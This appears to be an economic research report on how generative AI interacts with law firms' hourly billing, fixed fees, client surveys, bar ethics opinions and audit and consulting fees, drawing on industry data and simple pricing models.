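Demand for large law firms was on course for its strongest year since 2021, according to the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026), a summary of its Law Firm Financial Index. In January 2026 Thomson Reuters had forecast that demand would start to shrink by the middle of the year. Wells Fargo's survey of more than 140 firms found that hours rose by 4.8% and revenue by 12.4% in the first half of the year, according to LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures that Zhang and colleagues collected show that demand for litigation and employment work was still strong in the third quarter, while intellectual-property hours were roughly flat.

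Some of this work came from the AI boom, because companies need lawyers when they finance and build data centres. The boom may therefore be adding hours at the same firms where AI tools are removing them, and the totals show only the net result.

The Wells Fargo figures imply that revenue per hour rose by about 7%, less than the increase in agreed rates at the largest firms. Slow payment may explain part of the difference. The amount of work firms had not yet been paid for grew by 17.7%, and they took 5% longer to collect payment. If clients refuse to pay for some of that work, the rate increases will be worth less than they seem.

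Midsize firms gained hours fastest in late 2025, but in the first quarter of 2026 their growth was slightly below the average for all firms. By the second quarter, hours per lawyer were still falling at midsize firms while rising at larger ones. A steady shift of work from expensive firms to cheaper ones doesn't explain this reversal.

Junior lawyers show no sign yet of losing work to AI, although much of their work is drafting and document review. In the last quarter of 2025, the ratio of associates' hours to partners' hours reached its highest level in 17 years, according to the Thomson Reuters Institute. In the second quarter of 2026, associates worked more hours than a year earlier and equity partners worked fewer. The institute calls AI's effect on law firms so far "additive rather than substitutive", because firms have increased spending on both technology and lawyers.

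Thomson Reuters suggests that AI can take over associate work that clients already refuse to pay for. But associates' realisation rate is 85.6%, compared with 90.3% for all lawyers, so using AI for associate work protects only slightly more revenue than using it for an average hour, as calculated earlier.

### More billable time at Clio's customers

Clio sells practice-management software, mostly to smaller firms, and can see how its customers record and bill their time. Its *2026 Legal Trends Report*, published in October 2026, shows the average lawyer's billable time rising from 28% of an eight-hour day in 2016 to 39% (about 3.1 hours) in 2025 and a projected 42% (about 3.4 hours) in 2026.

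This fits the prediction that lawyers who bill by the hour will welcome AI for unbilled work. A lawyer who bills 39% of the day spends nearly five hours on things no client pays for. Turning 15 minutes of that into billed work would produce the whole projected increase. But the billable share had been rising for years, starting before generative AI existed, and software that records time more completely would raise it even if lawyers worked the same way.

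Clio also reports that firms using its AI earn 8.1% more per responsible lawyer, or about $1,800 a month, than comparable firms that don't. We would expect the opposite if AI were reducing hourly firms' revenue. However, Clio sells the AI, and growing firms may be the most willing to buy it. Comparing each firm's revenue before and after it started using the tool would give stronger evidence than comparing users with non-users.

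Lawyers report different effects of AI on revenue. In the October report, 64% of legal professionals at firms that use AI said it had helped revenue, up from 36% in 2025. An earlier 2026 report, also from Clio, covered only solo and small firms. More than 70% of them used AI, but fewer than a third had increased their revenue with it, according to Clio's *Small Law Firms Lag Larger Peers on Using AI to Grow Revenue*. Firm size may explain most of the difference. Many respondents were also Clio customers, including 1,202 of the nearly 3,000 in the earlier survey, according to Law360's *Small Law AI Use Isn't Translating Into Revenue, Report Says*.

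Small firms are not moving to flat fees as they adopt AI. Among the small and midsize firms whose bills the software company 8am processes, those that charge only by the hour outnumber those that charge only flat fees by nearly five to one. Flat fees lost ground over the past year (Ambrogi, 2026, *Reports of the Billable Hour's Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds*).

### When a firm loses work and raises its price

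The most expensive firms raised their rates fastest while clients were moving work to cheaper ones. Zhang and colleagues present a model that may explain this, in which losing work gives a firm a reason to charge more. All three authors work for micro1, which produces AI benchmarks, including three legal ones that the paper cites. They disclose this, and their findings on courts, jobs and law firms don't depend on the benchmarks.

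In the model, a premium firm competes with a cheaper rival. Events unfold in this order:

1. The client decides, for each matter, whether its lawyers may use AI. AI brings a benefit b but also a risk of error or leaked secrets, which costs more when more is at stake. If the matter is worth v and the client expects to lose a fraction ρ (rho) of that value, it permits AI when b is at least ρv. With a benefit of $2,000 and an expected loss of 1%, for example, it permits AI on matters worth up to $200,000.
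2. Each firm decides whether to pay the fixed cost of adopting AI, knowing that it can use it only on "flexible" matters, where clients permit it. On "restricted" matters it has to work as before.
3. The premium firm sets one price for all its work.
4. The client chooses a firm for each matter by weighing price against quality, its relationship with the firm and any benefit from AI.

Zhang and colleagues assume that clients are less sensitive to price on restricted matters. If the premium firm doesn't use AI itself, its most profitable markup over cost is

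Markup = 1 / (average price sensitivity of its work)

When the rival's AI improves, the premium firm loses mainly flexible work. The remaining work is less sensitive to price on average, weighted by volume, so the firm's best markup rises.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an hour of work costs the premium firm $700. If it raises its price by $100, it loses about 18% of its restricted work and 39% of its flexible work, which correspond to sensitivities of 0.2 and 0.5 per $100. The firm starts with 50 hours of each, so its average sensitivity is 0.35 and its best markup is $100/0.35, or about $286. The rival then improves its AI service by an amount clients value at $100 an hour.

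| | Before | After the rival improves |
|---|---|---|
| Premium firm's best price | $986 | $1,029 |
| Restricted hours | 50 | 46 |
| Flexible hours | 50 | 24 |
| Profit before fixed costs | $28,600 | $23,100 |

The firm raises its price by about 4%, loses 30% of its hours and earns 19% less. The higher price is its best response to better rivals, but they still leave it worse off. In 2025, by contrast, the largest firms' hours held steady and their profits rose sharply. The mechanism may have contributed to their rate increases, but something else, such as growth in the whole market, must have more than offset the lost work.

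The result also relies on the simplifying assumptions that the rival's fee and the premium firm's decision about whether to use AI are fixed. If the premium firm adopts AI too, its costs on flexible work fall and its better service wins back some of that price-sensitive work. Both effects push its best price down, while the rival's AI pushes it up. Zhang and colleagues leave it to others to test whether the clients most willing to pay for a premium firm are also the most likely to forbid AI.

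This model leaves out hourly billing, so a firm that saves time with AI keeps the saving, as it would under a fixed fee. Even so, a premium firm may have little reason to adopt AI if its clients forbid it on most of their matters. Slow adoption at a premium firm could therefore result from clients' restrictions rather than from how the firm charges.

### A higher average with no price increase

Average rates can also rise without any change in price. Suppose a firm bills the same number of hours at $1,200 and at $800, for an average of $1,000 an hour. If half the cheaper work goes elsewhere, the average rises to $1,067 and the firm's revenue falls by 20%.

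This effect probably accounts for only part of the 9.3% increase in 2025, because the largest firms' total hours didn't fall. To raise its average by 9% with the same total hours, the firm in the example would have to increase the $1,200 work from 50% of its hours to about 73%. Thomson Reuters says the very largest firms are concentrating on high-priced work for private equity investors, but a change that large in one year seems unlikely. Most of the increase probably came from clients paying more for similar work.

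Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the published averages can't separate the two. Separating them would require rates for the same kind of matter and for lawyers of the same seniority in both years.

### AI at firms with lower revenue per lawyer

The model suggests that firms competing for flexible work have more to gain from AI. To see whether these firms use more AI, Zhang and colleagues took ratings from Chambers Associate, a careers guide that surveys junior lawyers. The guide sorted 64 firms into four tiers by how well they had integrated AI, and financial data were available for 41 of them.

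Firms in the top tier for AI integration averaged $1.30 million in revenue per lawyer, compared with $1.61 million in the bottom tier. The rank correlation between weaker AI integration and higher revenue per lawyer was a modest 0.32 (p = 0.04), where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

Firm size is one alternative explanation. Top-tier firms averaged about 2,030 lawyers, compared with 1,410 in the bottom tier, and a larger firm can spread the cost of an AI system over more people. The ratings also reflect associates' opinions of their firm, which may depend on training and publicity as much as on how often lawyers use the tools. Associates' ratings in Vault, another careers guide, are broadly similar, with 60% of the top-tier firms and none of the bottom-tier firms in its top 30 for technology. But both guides survey associates, so the similarity doesn't show how much AI the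 firms use.

The study doesn't record how much of each firm's revenue comes from fixed fees, the most important variable for judging the effect of billing. Firms with lower revenue per lawyer may do more routine work, which is easier to price in advance. If so, fixed fees could explain the correlation just as well as competition could.

### Work that clients do themselves

If hourly billing kept outside firms from using AI, companies would have a reason to do more legal work with their own lawyers, because they gain from the time those lawyers save, whatever outside firms charge. In the model, a company takes a type of work in-house when it needs more than F/(p − c) hours of it a year, where F is the fixed cost of an in-house team, p is the outside price per hour and c is the in-house cost per hour.

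If bringing work in-house has a fixed cost of $300,000 and then costs $200 an hour, compared with $800 an hour for an outside firm, a company breaks even at 500 hours of work. If AI cuts the fixed cost to $240,000, the threshold falls to 400 hours, and more companies should bring the work in-house. But if AI also lets outside firms lower their price to $600 an hour, the threshold rises to 600 hours, and work may move to outside firms instead.

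Lawyers' jobs have not clearly shifted in-house so far. Among lawyers employed in the private sector, the share working outside the legal-services industry grew from 22.8% in 2010 to 28.7% in 2019, then barely changed, reaching 29.0% in 2024. Zhang and colleagues also found no tendency for industries with more AI use to hire more in-house lawyers. However, the data end in 2024, and some work may have moved in-house without a shift in jobs, because in-house lawyers using AI could take on more work without new hires.

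Another possible reason is that AI has been too unreliable to replace outside lawyers on a whole matter. On a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, the best system met every requirement on about 7% of tasks in May 2026 and 25% in October. If AI keeps improving at that rate, this explanation may not hold for long.

Individuals seem to have responded faster than companies. In federal civil cases other than prisoners' petitions, the share in which at least one party had no lawyer stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022, then reached 16.8% in fiscal 2025. Prisoners have little access to AI chatbots, so Zhang and colleagues used prisoners' petitions as a comparison group in 89 court districts. Relative to the share in those petitions, the share in other cases rose by 6.6 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, or 5.7 after they allowed for an earlier trend. It rose most in types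 of case that require a full written complaint. In civil rights cases, for example, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from an average of 26% before 2023 to 38% in 2025.

Some of these people would otherwise have hired a lawyer, and others would not have sued. Suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 80% of the time, while people who represent themselves win 40% of the time and spend effort worth $4,000 on the paperwork. Representing yourself is the best choice for claims worth between $10,000 and $15,000. If AI halves the effort, that range widens to between $5,000 and $20,000. People with claims between $5,000 and $10,000 now sue instead of giving up, and people with claims between $15,000 and $20,000 represent themselves instead of hiring a lawyer.

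The court figures suggest that new cases account for much of the increase. Between 2022 and 2025, cases with an unrepresented party grew by 86%, but cases in which every party had a lawyer also grew by 21%. Inflation-adjusted household spending on legal services was 12% above its pre-pandemic trend in 2025. The choice of starting year matters, though, because fully represented cases in 2025 were still 3% below their 2019 level.

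People who represent themselves have no fee to lose when AI saves time, so the increase fits the idea that AI spreads quickly where the user keeps the benefit. But they also don't need a client's permission or have a professional reputation to protect, which could also explain the increase. Zhang and colleagues add that the timing alone can't establish whether the cause was AI or other gradual changes.

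### What strong hours imply about hourly billing

Total hours are a poor measure of AI's effect because demand changes at the same time. Thomson Reuters found that law firms' hours grew by 1.9% in 2025. Firms would record about that much growth if demand rose by 1.9% and AI had no effect, or if demand rose by 5% and AI removed 3% of the hours needed to do the work.

Comparing practice areas reduces this problem, since AI does better in some than in others. Zhang and colleagues found no systematic sign that hours fell faster after 2022 in the areas where AI is most capable. AI scores well on patent and tax work, and hours in those areas did decline, but much of the decline came before generative AI was widely available. The comparison could miss a moderate effect because it covers only eight practice areas, which have very different business cycles.

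The figures are evidence against the claim that AI was already doing serious financial harm to law firms by mid-2026, but they are consistent with the claim that hourly billing slows AI adoption. Hours stayed high, as they would if lawyers avoided using AI on billable work to protect their hours. They would also have stayed high if lawyers had used AI heavily and filled the freed time with new work.

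Hourly billing costs firms that use AI less in a busy market, because they can resell the hours AI frees. The market was busy in 2025 and 2026, so those years tested hourly billing under favorable conditions. In a downturn, firms would find it harder to fill their lawyers' freed hours, and clients would probably resist rate increases, as they did after the financial crisis. According to Thomson Reuters, rate growth stayed low for nearly a decade after that crisis.

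Billing software companies may already have the data for a more direct comparison. Clio knows which customers use its AI, how many hours they record and how they charge for each matter. It could compare hourly and flat-fee matters of the same type within the same firm, before and after the firm started using AI. If hourly billing discourages lawyers from using AI, they should use it more often on flat-fee matters, and the hours they record on those matters should fall more.

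## Surveys of lawyers and clients on AI, fixed fees and billing rules

Most of the evidence on how fees affect lawyers' use of AI comes from surveys of lawyers and their clients. Four surveys cover different parts of the profession. 8am's survey, described in LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026), mostly reached very small firms. Wolters Kluwer's *Making legal AI work* (2026) covers law firms and corporate legal departments. Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) also includes accountants and government lawyers. Everlaw's *Generative AI's Growing Strategic Value for Corporate Law Departments*, a 2025 survey with the Association of Corporate Counsel, covers only in-house legal staff, who usually earn a salary from the company they advise.

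| Survey | Who answered | What it asked about fees or clients | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8am | Over 1,300 legal professionals, 83% at firms with five lawyers or fewer | How AI could affect the firm's billing | Payment and office software for small firms |
| Wolters Kluwer | Law firms and legal departments (its summary gives no number) | Whether AI will make hourly billing much less common | Legal software and information |
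| Thomson Reuters | 1,514 professionals in 27 countries | Whether clients want outside firms to use AI | Legal research and an AI assistant |
| Everlaw | 657 in-house legal staff in 30 countries | Whether clients will push firms to change how they deliver and price services | AI software for reviewing documents |

All four sponsors gain if lawyers believe that their competitors are buying AI. In another 2026 survey, Thomson Reuters found that 41% of professionals lacked AI tools designed for professional work. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026) points out that this description closely matches how Thomson Reuters markets its own product.

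The choice of respondents can matter as much as the sponsor. Thomson Reuters drew its sample from its own lists and kept only people familiar with AI, so its survey probably overstates how many professionals use AI. More than a third of 8am's respondents were paralegals or support staff, who don't set their firm's fees.

### AI use under different fees

Lawyers who bill clients and lawyers on a salary seem to have adopted AI at similar rates. In autumn 2025, 69% of respondents to 8am's survey used general-purpose AI tools for work. Among the American in-house staff whom Everlaw surveyed that year, 67% were using generative AI in their practice (52%) or testing it (15%).

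In-house departments may since have moved ahead. Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report* (2026), a later survey of 300 American in-house professionals, found that 86% used AI, while Clio found 71% among lawyers who practise alone and 75% at small firms. The difference could be because in-house lawyers are salaried and lose no fees when they finish sooner. It could also be because they don't need an outside client's permission to put documents into an AI tool.

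The wording of a survey question can easily produce differences this large. Clio's *AI-powered legal practices surge* reported from its 2024 survey that 79% of legal professionals used AI. For the same year, 8am reported 27%, but it asked only about general-purpose generative AI.

Immigration lawyers often charge a flat fee per application. In the 8am survey, 40% of them used AI every day, compared with 28% of all respondents. According to LawNext, 8am attributes the higher use to the many repetitive forms and the communication in several languages that immigration work requires. Those features also make the work easy to price in advance, so flat fees and heavy AI use could have the same cause.

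Fixed-fee lawyers may use AI more because they do more routine work, not because of how they charge. None of these surveys can rule this out, since firms choose both their fees and their tools. In an invented example, 70% of lawyers who do routine work and 30% of lawyers who do unusual work use AI daily, whatever they charge. If three-quarters of fixed-fee lawyers but only a quarter of hourly lawyers do routine work, a survey will find daily use at 60% among fixed-fee lawyers and 40% among hourly lawyers, even though the fee has no effect. It would help to ask lawyers who charge both ways whether they used AI on their last hourly matter and on their last fixed-fee matter of the same type.

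Contingency fees should also encourage lawyers to use AI. A lawyer who earns a third of a $90,000 settlement makes $300 an hour if the case takes 100 hours and $500 an hour if AI cuts it to 60. Personal injury lawyers, who mostly work this way, made up 12% of the 8am sample. Yet 8am's report highlights immigration lawyers' daily use of AI, which suggests that the type of work affects adoption at least as much as a fee that rewards speed.

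Hourly billing is more likely to limit how much paid work lawyers do with AI than to stop them using it at all. *Can AI Beat the Billable Hour?*, an article from the legal network Legal.io, cites a survey by Persuit, which helps companies collect bids from law firms. The survey found that 53.33% of the world's hundred largest law firms used generative AI in billable work, but most said it affected 5% of that work or less.

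We would expect this pattern if firms kept AI away from billable work, but we would also expect it with any new and unreliable tool. The survey dates from an early stage of adoption, and its percentages are consistent with a sample of only 15 firms. The same article quotes executives at legal AI companies who blame hourly billing for their difficulty in selling to large firms, though they presumably have an incentive to blame billing rather than their own products.

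Among AI users in the 8am survey, 38% said they saved one to five hours a week and 14% said six to ten. Above the Law (2026) calculates that losing six to ten hours a week at $300 an hour would cost a lawyer $86,000 to $144,000 a year, assuming clients would have paid for every hour saved. Clio's customers spent an average of 39% of their day on billable work in 2025. If the same share of the saved hours were billable, the loss would be about $34,000 to $56,000. Both calculations rely on lawyers' own estimates of the time they save.

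### Interviews at ten large firms

Couture's interviews for the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession give the clearest account of how large firms that bill by the hour plan to avoid such losses. Couture spoke to chief operating officers and partners in charge of AI at ten firms. All the firms expected their lawyers to become much more productive, but none expected to need fewer of them.

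None of the firms planned to charge clients directly for its investment in AI. One interviewee expected clients to recognise the extra value and pay for it through higher rates. Half the firms would consider taking on lower-margin work that they now leave to smaller firms or other providers, if AI made it efficient enough. In the incentive model, a firm could then refill a larger share of the hours AI frees, but at a lower hourly rate.

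Couture thinks hourly billing survives partly because firms also use recorded hours to manage performance and set pay.

The interviewees said clients were comfortable with current fees and wanted faster, better work more than lower bills. But they were describing their own customers, and people who run a firm's AI programme have reason to be optimistic about it. The interviews also seem to have taken place around the end of 2024, before AI agents could do long pieces of legal work.

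### How common alternative fees are

Figures for alternative fee arrangements, such as fixed fees, can differ widely depending on whether they count firms, matters or revenue. Suppose four of the five law firms in a market offer fixed fees, and the five firms together handle 100 matters. Half are trademark filings at a fixed fee of $2,000 each, and half are lawsuits billed by the hour that bring in a total of $18,000 each. In this market, 80% of firms offer fixed fees, 50% of matters have one, and fixed fees bring in 10% of revenue.

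Much of the disagreement between published figures comes from mixing these measures. The earlier figures of about 8% to 16% for American companies and large firms mostly measure spending or revenue. The 53% figure for fixed fees in the UK and Ireland is a share of matters, from a survey of more than 500 legal professionals, according to Legal Futures. Surveys that ask whether firms offer alternative fees at all produce the highest figures but are the least useful for understanding incentives, because a firm that does one fixed-fee job a year can answer yes.

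Clio found that the share of cases on which firms charged flat fees grew by 34% between 2016 and 2024. This is a relative increase, which can sound larger than it is. If the share had been 20% in 2016, for example, it would have risen to about 27%.

Clio reports that 86% of solo lawyers and 78% of small firms have not changed their pricing in response to AI, compared with 51% of mid-sized firms and 46% of the largest. Some of the solo lawyers may have had no reason to change, since a lawyer who already charges a flat fee for a will or a visa earns the same fee in less time.

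Many lawyers and clients expect hourly billing to decline soon. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 62% of respondents in legal departments and 57% in law firms thought AI would make hourly billing significantly less common. In Everlaw's 2026 survey, 81% of in-house respondents expected most legal work to be priced by outcome within five years, and 17% expected it within one. But only 22% of small-firm respondents in the 8am survey expected more fixed or alternative fees.

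The record so far gives these forecasts little support. If alternative fees keep growing at their pace since fiscal 2018, they would take about 130 years to reach half of revenue at the 200 highest-grossing US law firms. AI could speed this up, but people in the legal industry have talked about the end of hourly billing for decades. Dean Sonderegger, who runs a legal software business at Wolters Kluwer, says fixed fees don't suit some matters, including open-ended advice and some kinds of litigation.

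### Shadow billing

Law firms often base a fixed fee on the hours they expect to work. A client who asks for a shadow bill can compare that estimate with the hours the firm actually worked.

In the earlier example, the firm charges a fixed $8,000 for a matter that used to take 20 hours at $400 an hour. With AI the matter takes 12 hours, so the firm earns about $667 an hour. The client sees the 12 hours on the shadow bill and offers $4,800 for the next such matter. At that price, the firm earns no more than it would under hourly billing. If the firm does ten of these matters a year and the client renegotiates annually, the firm earns $32,000 more than under hourly billing in the first year, minus the cost of the tool, and nothing extra after that.

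Economists call this a ratchet effect, because good performance raises the standard for future work. Medicare does something similar when it lowers the fee for a procedure that doctors have learned to do faster. A firm that expects clients to lower its fixed fees in this way has less reason to use AI on that work, or at least to let clients see how much time it saves.

Clients can work out an hourly price without a shadow bill. Law firms complained to Thomson Reuters that a client's purchasing staff will divide any fixed price by the estimated hours and compare the result with last year's rates. Clients said they were waiting for firms to propose new ways of charging.

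### What clients ask for

In the 2025 Everlaw survey, 61% of in-house respondents said their team was likely to push for a change in how law firms deliver and price their services, though only 24% said "very likely". Yet 80% said their department neither encouraged nor required its outside firms to use AI. These answers are compatible because the first is about future plans and the second about current practice, and a client can want a lower bill without caring how the firm achieves it.

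Most of the encouragement was informal. About a fifth of departments encouraged or required AI, and roughly a third of those, or about 7% of all departments, had put it in their guidelines for outside lawyers or their requests for bids. Nearly three-fifths didn't know whether their law firms used AI on their matters.

In the Thomson Reuters survey, 41% of law firm respondents and 37% of those at tax firms said some clients had told them they should use AI and others had told them they shouldn't. A firm that bills by the hour and uses little AI may therefore be following clients' instructions rather than protecting its fees.

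Clients of small firms rarely ask about savings from AI. In 8am's *2026 Legal Industry Report* (2026), only 6% of respondents said clients were asking for AI-related price cuts. According to 8am, 8% had clients who often asked for proof that AI had made the work more efficient, though LawNext gives the figure as 3%. Many of these clients are individuals with a divorce, an injury or a criminal charge, who may hire a lawyer once in their lives and have little idea how long the work should take.

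Large companies are better placed to bargain. At a panel in New Delhi in August 2026, Amitabh Lal Das, the chief lawyer of Hyundai Motor India, said law firms should stop charging the company for research that AI can do. Das gave the example of a seven-hour associate task that AI could cut to ten minutes (Thyagarajan, 2026, *Law firms should bill fewer hours when AI cuts time spent*).

Reports of savings from AI became much more common within a year. In the 2025 Everlaw survey, 59% of in-house respondents had seen no noticeable savings from their outside firms' use of AI, and only 7% had seen lower total costs for a matter. A year later, just 8% reported no savings, while 56% reported "moderate" savings, 23% "slight" and 13% "significant" (Pasternak, 2026, *New Research*, Everlaw website).

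Some of this change probably comes from differences between the surveys. The first covered 30 countries and included a "not sure" option, which 15% of respondents chose. The second covered only the United States and apparently had no such option, since the percentages for its four answers add up to 100%.

The 2026 survey also found that 54% of in-house teams were already sending less work to law firms because of AI, and another 44% expected to within a year. Yet large firms' hours and revenue grew in the first half of 2026. Both can be true if companies' need for legal work grew faster than they moved it in-house, but the survey doesn't measure how much work moved.

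Other recent surveys had similar findings, and their sponsors also stand to gain. *9 in 10 in-house legal teams move or consider moving work* (Taylor, 2026) reports on a survey by Axiom, which supplies lawyers to companies and competes with law firms. The survey's headline figure combines teams that have moved work with teams that are only considering it. *Clients pressure firm and in-house lawyers to adopt legal AI* (Carolino, 2026) reports on a survey by the legal software company DISCO, which found that clients were pressing lawyers to adopt AI but respondents were unsure how to predict its cost.

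### Reliability, confidentiality and training

Lawyers usually give other reasons for holding back from AI. In the 8am survey, 46% named data security as a significant barrier to adoption across the firm, 42% named ethical concerns, 39% named distrust of the results, and 39% named the risk to privilege, the rule that keeps lawyers' communications with clients confidential. Only 24% named cost. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 39% cited inadequate training and resources.

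In-house lawyers have similar worries, although AI doesn't threaten their fees. Bloomberg Government's *Most In-House Litigation Teams Using Advanced AI, Despite Risks* (2026) reports on a September 2025 poll of company litigation teams by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. About 64% of the teams used customised generative AI, but 59% said managing litigation risks from AI was a challenge. Changing how law firms charge would not remove these concerns.

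Everlaw reports that the share of American non-users who distrusted AI's output rose from 45% in 2024 to 82% in 2025, but this rise deserves little weight because the 82% was probably nine people out of eleven. Only 2% of Everlaw's American respondents were neither using AI nor planning to, and every percentage for that group in 2025 is a multiple of one-eleventh.

Lawyers may also be reluctant to say in a survey that they avoid AI to protect their income, especially if that isn't one of the listed answers. Harrington, in *Show Me the Incentives*, argues that the two kinds of barrier reinforce each other. A partner who adopts AI risks an embarrassing mistake now in return for an uncertain gain later, and hourly billing makes that gain smaller. Harrington therefore expects change to come mainly from clients and cheaper competitors, including new AI-based firms.

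### What lawyers may charge for AI-assisted work

Professional rules limit how a firm can respond when AI reduces its billable hours. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies the association's model rule that fees must be reasonable. Under the opinion, a lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes giving an AI tool the information for a court filing may charge only for those 15 minutes and the time spent checking the draft.

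Under the same opinion, a firm should normally treat software that it uses for all its work as overhead, but it may pass on the actual cost of a tool billed per use if the client agrees. In the worked example, this would let the hourly firm recover the $200 it spent on AI, but not the $3,200 in lost fees. A speaker at a Wolters Kluwer webinar said some firms have begun to add technology charges, while another speaker doubted that clients would accept them on top of the usual bill.

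Training is a barrier to AI adoption partly because lawyers generally can't bill a client for learning to use a tool they will use for other clients too. If a lawyer gives up 20 hours of paid work at $400 an hour to train, the firm bears the whole $8,000 cost.

More controversially, the opinion warns that charging the same flat fee as before may be unreasonable if AI lets a lawyer finish much faster. If applied strictly, this advice would remove much of the advantage of fixed fees. A firm that had to cut its $8,000 fee to $4,800 because the work now took 12 hours would be no better off than one that billed by the hour.

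Virginia's state bar disagrees in its Legal Ethics Opinion 1901, which treats time as only one factor in a reasonable fee, with others such as the lawyer's skill, the difficulty of the work and the result. A lawyer there doesn't have to lower a flat fee just because AI made the work faster, but must be able to justify the fee and explain it to the client. The American Bar Association's opinions are advisory, and each state enforces its own rules, so the incentive to use AI on fixed-fee work could vary by state.

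Courts face a similar problem when they order the losing side to pay the winner's lawyers, as they often do in American civil rights cases. The judge usually multiplies a reasonable number of hours by a reasonable rate to get a figure called the lodestar. At $400 an hour, a lawyer who used AI and spent 12 hours would receive $4,800, while one who spent 20 hours without it might receive $8,000. Lawyers who take these cases without charging the client may therefore have the same reason to avoid AI as lawyers who bill by the hour.

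A judge can reverse that incentive by refusing to award costs for hours that AI would have saved. An Ontario judge came close to this in 2018, before generative AI, in *Cass v. 1410088 Ontario Inc.*, reducing the costs awarded to the winner and remarking that AI would have cut the lawyers' preparation time significantly. In *Drummond v. Cadillac Fairview*, another Ontario case that year, the judge allowed a claim for the cost of computer-assisted research and welcomed further advances in AI.

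A better-known American decision, *J.G. v. New York City Department of Education* (2024), concerned rates rather than hours. A law firm cited ChatGPT's estimate of a reasonable hourly rate to support its own. Judge Paul Engelmayer gave the estimate no weight and awarded less than half of what the firm requested, mostly for other reasons.

Hours can matter even when lawyers earn a percentage of a class-action settlement, because many judges check the percentage against the lodestar. Lawyers who ask for $3 million after working 4,000 hours at $500 an hour have a lodestar of $2 million, so they are asking for 1.5 times that amount. If AI had halved their hours, the same request would be three times the lodestar, and the judge would be more likely to reduce it.

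## Case reports of fee changes in accounting, consulting and new law firms

Clients have said in surveys what they want from AI, and company accounts and press reports show what a few of them have obtained. Auditing has the longest record because listed American companies disclose what they pay their auditors each year.

### Audit fees before generative AI

Accounting firms hired AI specialists well before chatbots appeared. Researchers used the résumés of more than 310,000 employees to trace those hires at the 36 largest US accounting firms between 2010 and 2019. AI in auditing was then mostly software that looked for unusual entries and signs of fraud. Staff with AI skills grew from 0.08% of the workforce in 2010 to only 0.37% in 2019.

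Fees fell slightly at the firms that invested most in AI. If a firm's share of AI staff grew by one standard deviation more over three years, its fee for a given audit was 0.9% lower a year later and 2.1% lower after three years. The firm also employed 3.6% fewer accountants after three years and 7.1% fewer after four, with the losses concentrated among junior staff. Fees per accountant rose, so the firms seem to have kept part of the saving and passed on the rest. Clients were also less likely to have to correct their accounts later.

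These are correlations, and firms that hired AI specialists early may have differed in other ways. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* instead reports that AI left audit fees unchanged and increased the number of auditor jobs, especially junior and mid-level ones. It looks at individual audit offices, whereas the résumé study counted staff across whole firms. An office that uses AI heavily could take work and staff from the firm's other offices while the firm as a whole shrinks, so both findings about jobs could be right. Clients would hardly have noticed the difference between the two findings on fees, which were no change and a 2% fall over three years.

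### KPMG asks its own auditor for a discount

In 2025 KPMG, one of the world's largest auditors, pressed its own auditor, Grant Thornton UK, for a lower fee on the grounds that AI was making audits cheaper. KPMG threatened to find another auditor if it didn't get a significant reduction. *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026), a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times, attributes this account to people familiar with the talks. The client was KPMG International, the UK body that coordinates KPMG's national firms. Its published accounts show that it paid $357,000 for the 2025 audit, 14% less than the $416,000 for 2024.

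AI may not explain the whole reduction. KPMG also argued that its books were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton, after several years, knew them well enough to work faster. Neither firm would discuss the negotiations. Nobody has published how much Grant Thornton saved, so the share of savings it passed on to KPMG is unknown, and some or all of the $59,000 discount may have come out of its profit.

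Other clients have not yet had the same success. A survey by Ideagen Audit Analytics, published in November 2025, found that average audit fees had risen in every European country but one. Grant Thornton said its fees reflect the cost of both people and technology. KPMG International said that AI systems are expensive to develop and run, and that their main benefit in auditing will probably be better quality.

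### What clients can see

KPMG was in a strong position to bargain because it knows how long an audit takes. Most clients know much less about the work they are buying. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos (2026) base a theory of consulting fees on this problem in *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI*, a paper from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. In their principal-agent model, a client (the principal) hires a consultant (the agent) but can't observe the consultant's effort, so the client can only pay according to what it does observe, such as recorded hours or the result.

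Each of these is an imperfect signal of effort. Hours are a poor signal if the client can't tell what the work really cost the consultant. A result is a poor signal if it is hard to measure, or if it depends on much besides the consultant's work. In the model, the best contract relies more on the clearer signal:

Weight on results ÷ weight on hours = noise in hours ÷ noise in results

Noise here means variance, which measures how widely a signal scatters around the true effort. The noise in results comes from measurement error and outside events.

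AI affects the two signals, hours and results, at different stages. At first, consultants use AI internally, where the client doesn't see it. A report that takes a consultant two hours and a lot of computing may look the same to the client as one that takes an analyst two weeks, so hours become a noisier signal. Later, the consultant may leave an AI agent running in the client's own systems, where it records what it does. Results then become easier to measure, but the records don't show whether sales rose because of the agent or because a competitor closed.

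Suppose, using invented numbers, that the noise in hours rises from 2 to 10 when consultants start to use AI, and that measurement error in the result falls from 6 to 0 when an agent starts recording it. Noise from outside events stays at 4 for a project such as detecting fraudulent payments, and at 30 for one such as advising on strategy. The table shows the share of the combined weight on the two signals that goes to results.

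| Stage | Fraud detection | Strategy advice |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 17% | 5% |
| Consultants use AI internally | 50% | 22% |
| An agent also records results exactly | 71% | 25% |

For strategy advice, perfect measurement hardly changes the contract. Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos conclude that outcome-based fees will spread only where the client can separate the consultant's contribution from other influences on the outcome. Elsewhere they expect fees to remain a mix of fixed and variable. The percentages in the table apply only to the variable part. In the model, most of the fee is fixed when both signals are noisy, because the consultant would want extra pay for bearing the risk of a variable fee, while the signals would give the client little information about effort.

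Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos worry that a client on an hourly contract pays for hours that no longer correspond to the work, which is a different objection to hourly billing from the one about lost revenue. The client has a serious problem if consultants record time they didn't spend, or raise their rates in ways the client can't assess. If they record their hours honestly at an unchanged rate, the client gets the whole saving, as in the earlier legal example, and it is the consultant who has a reason to change the fee.

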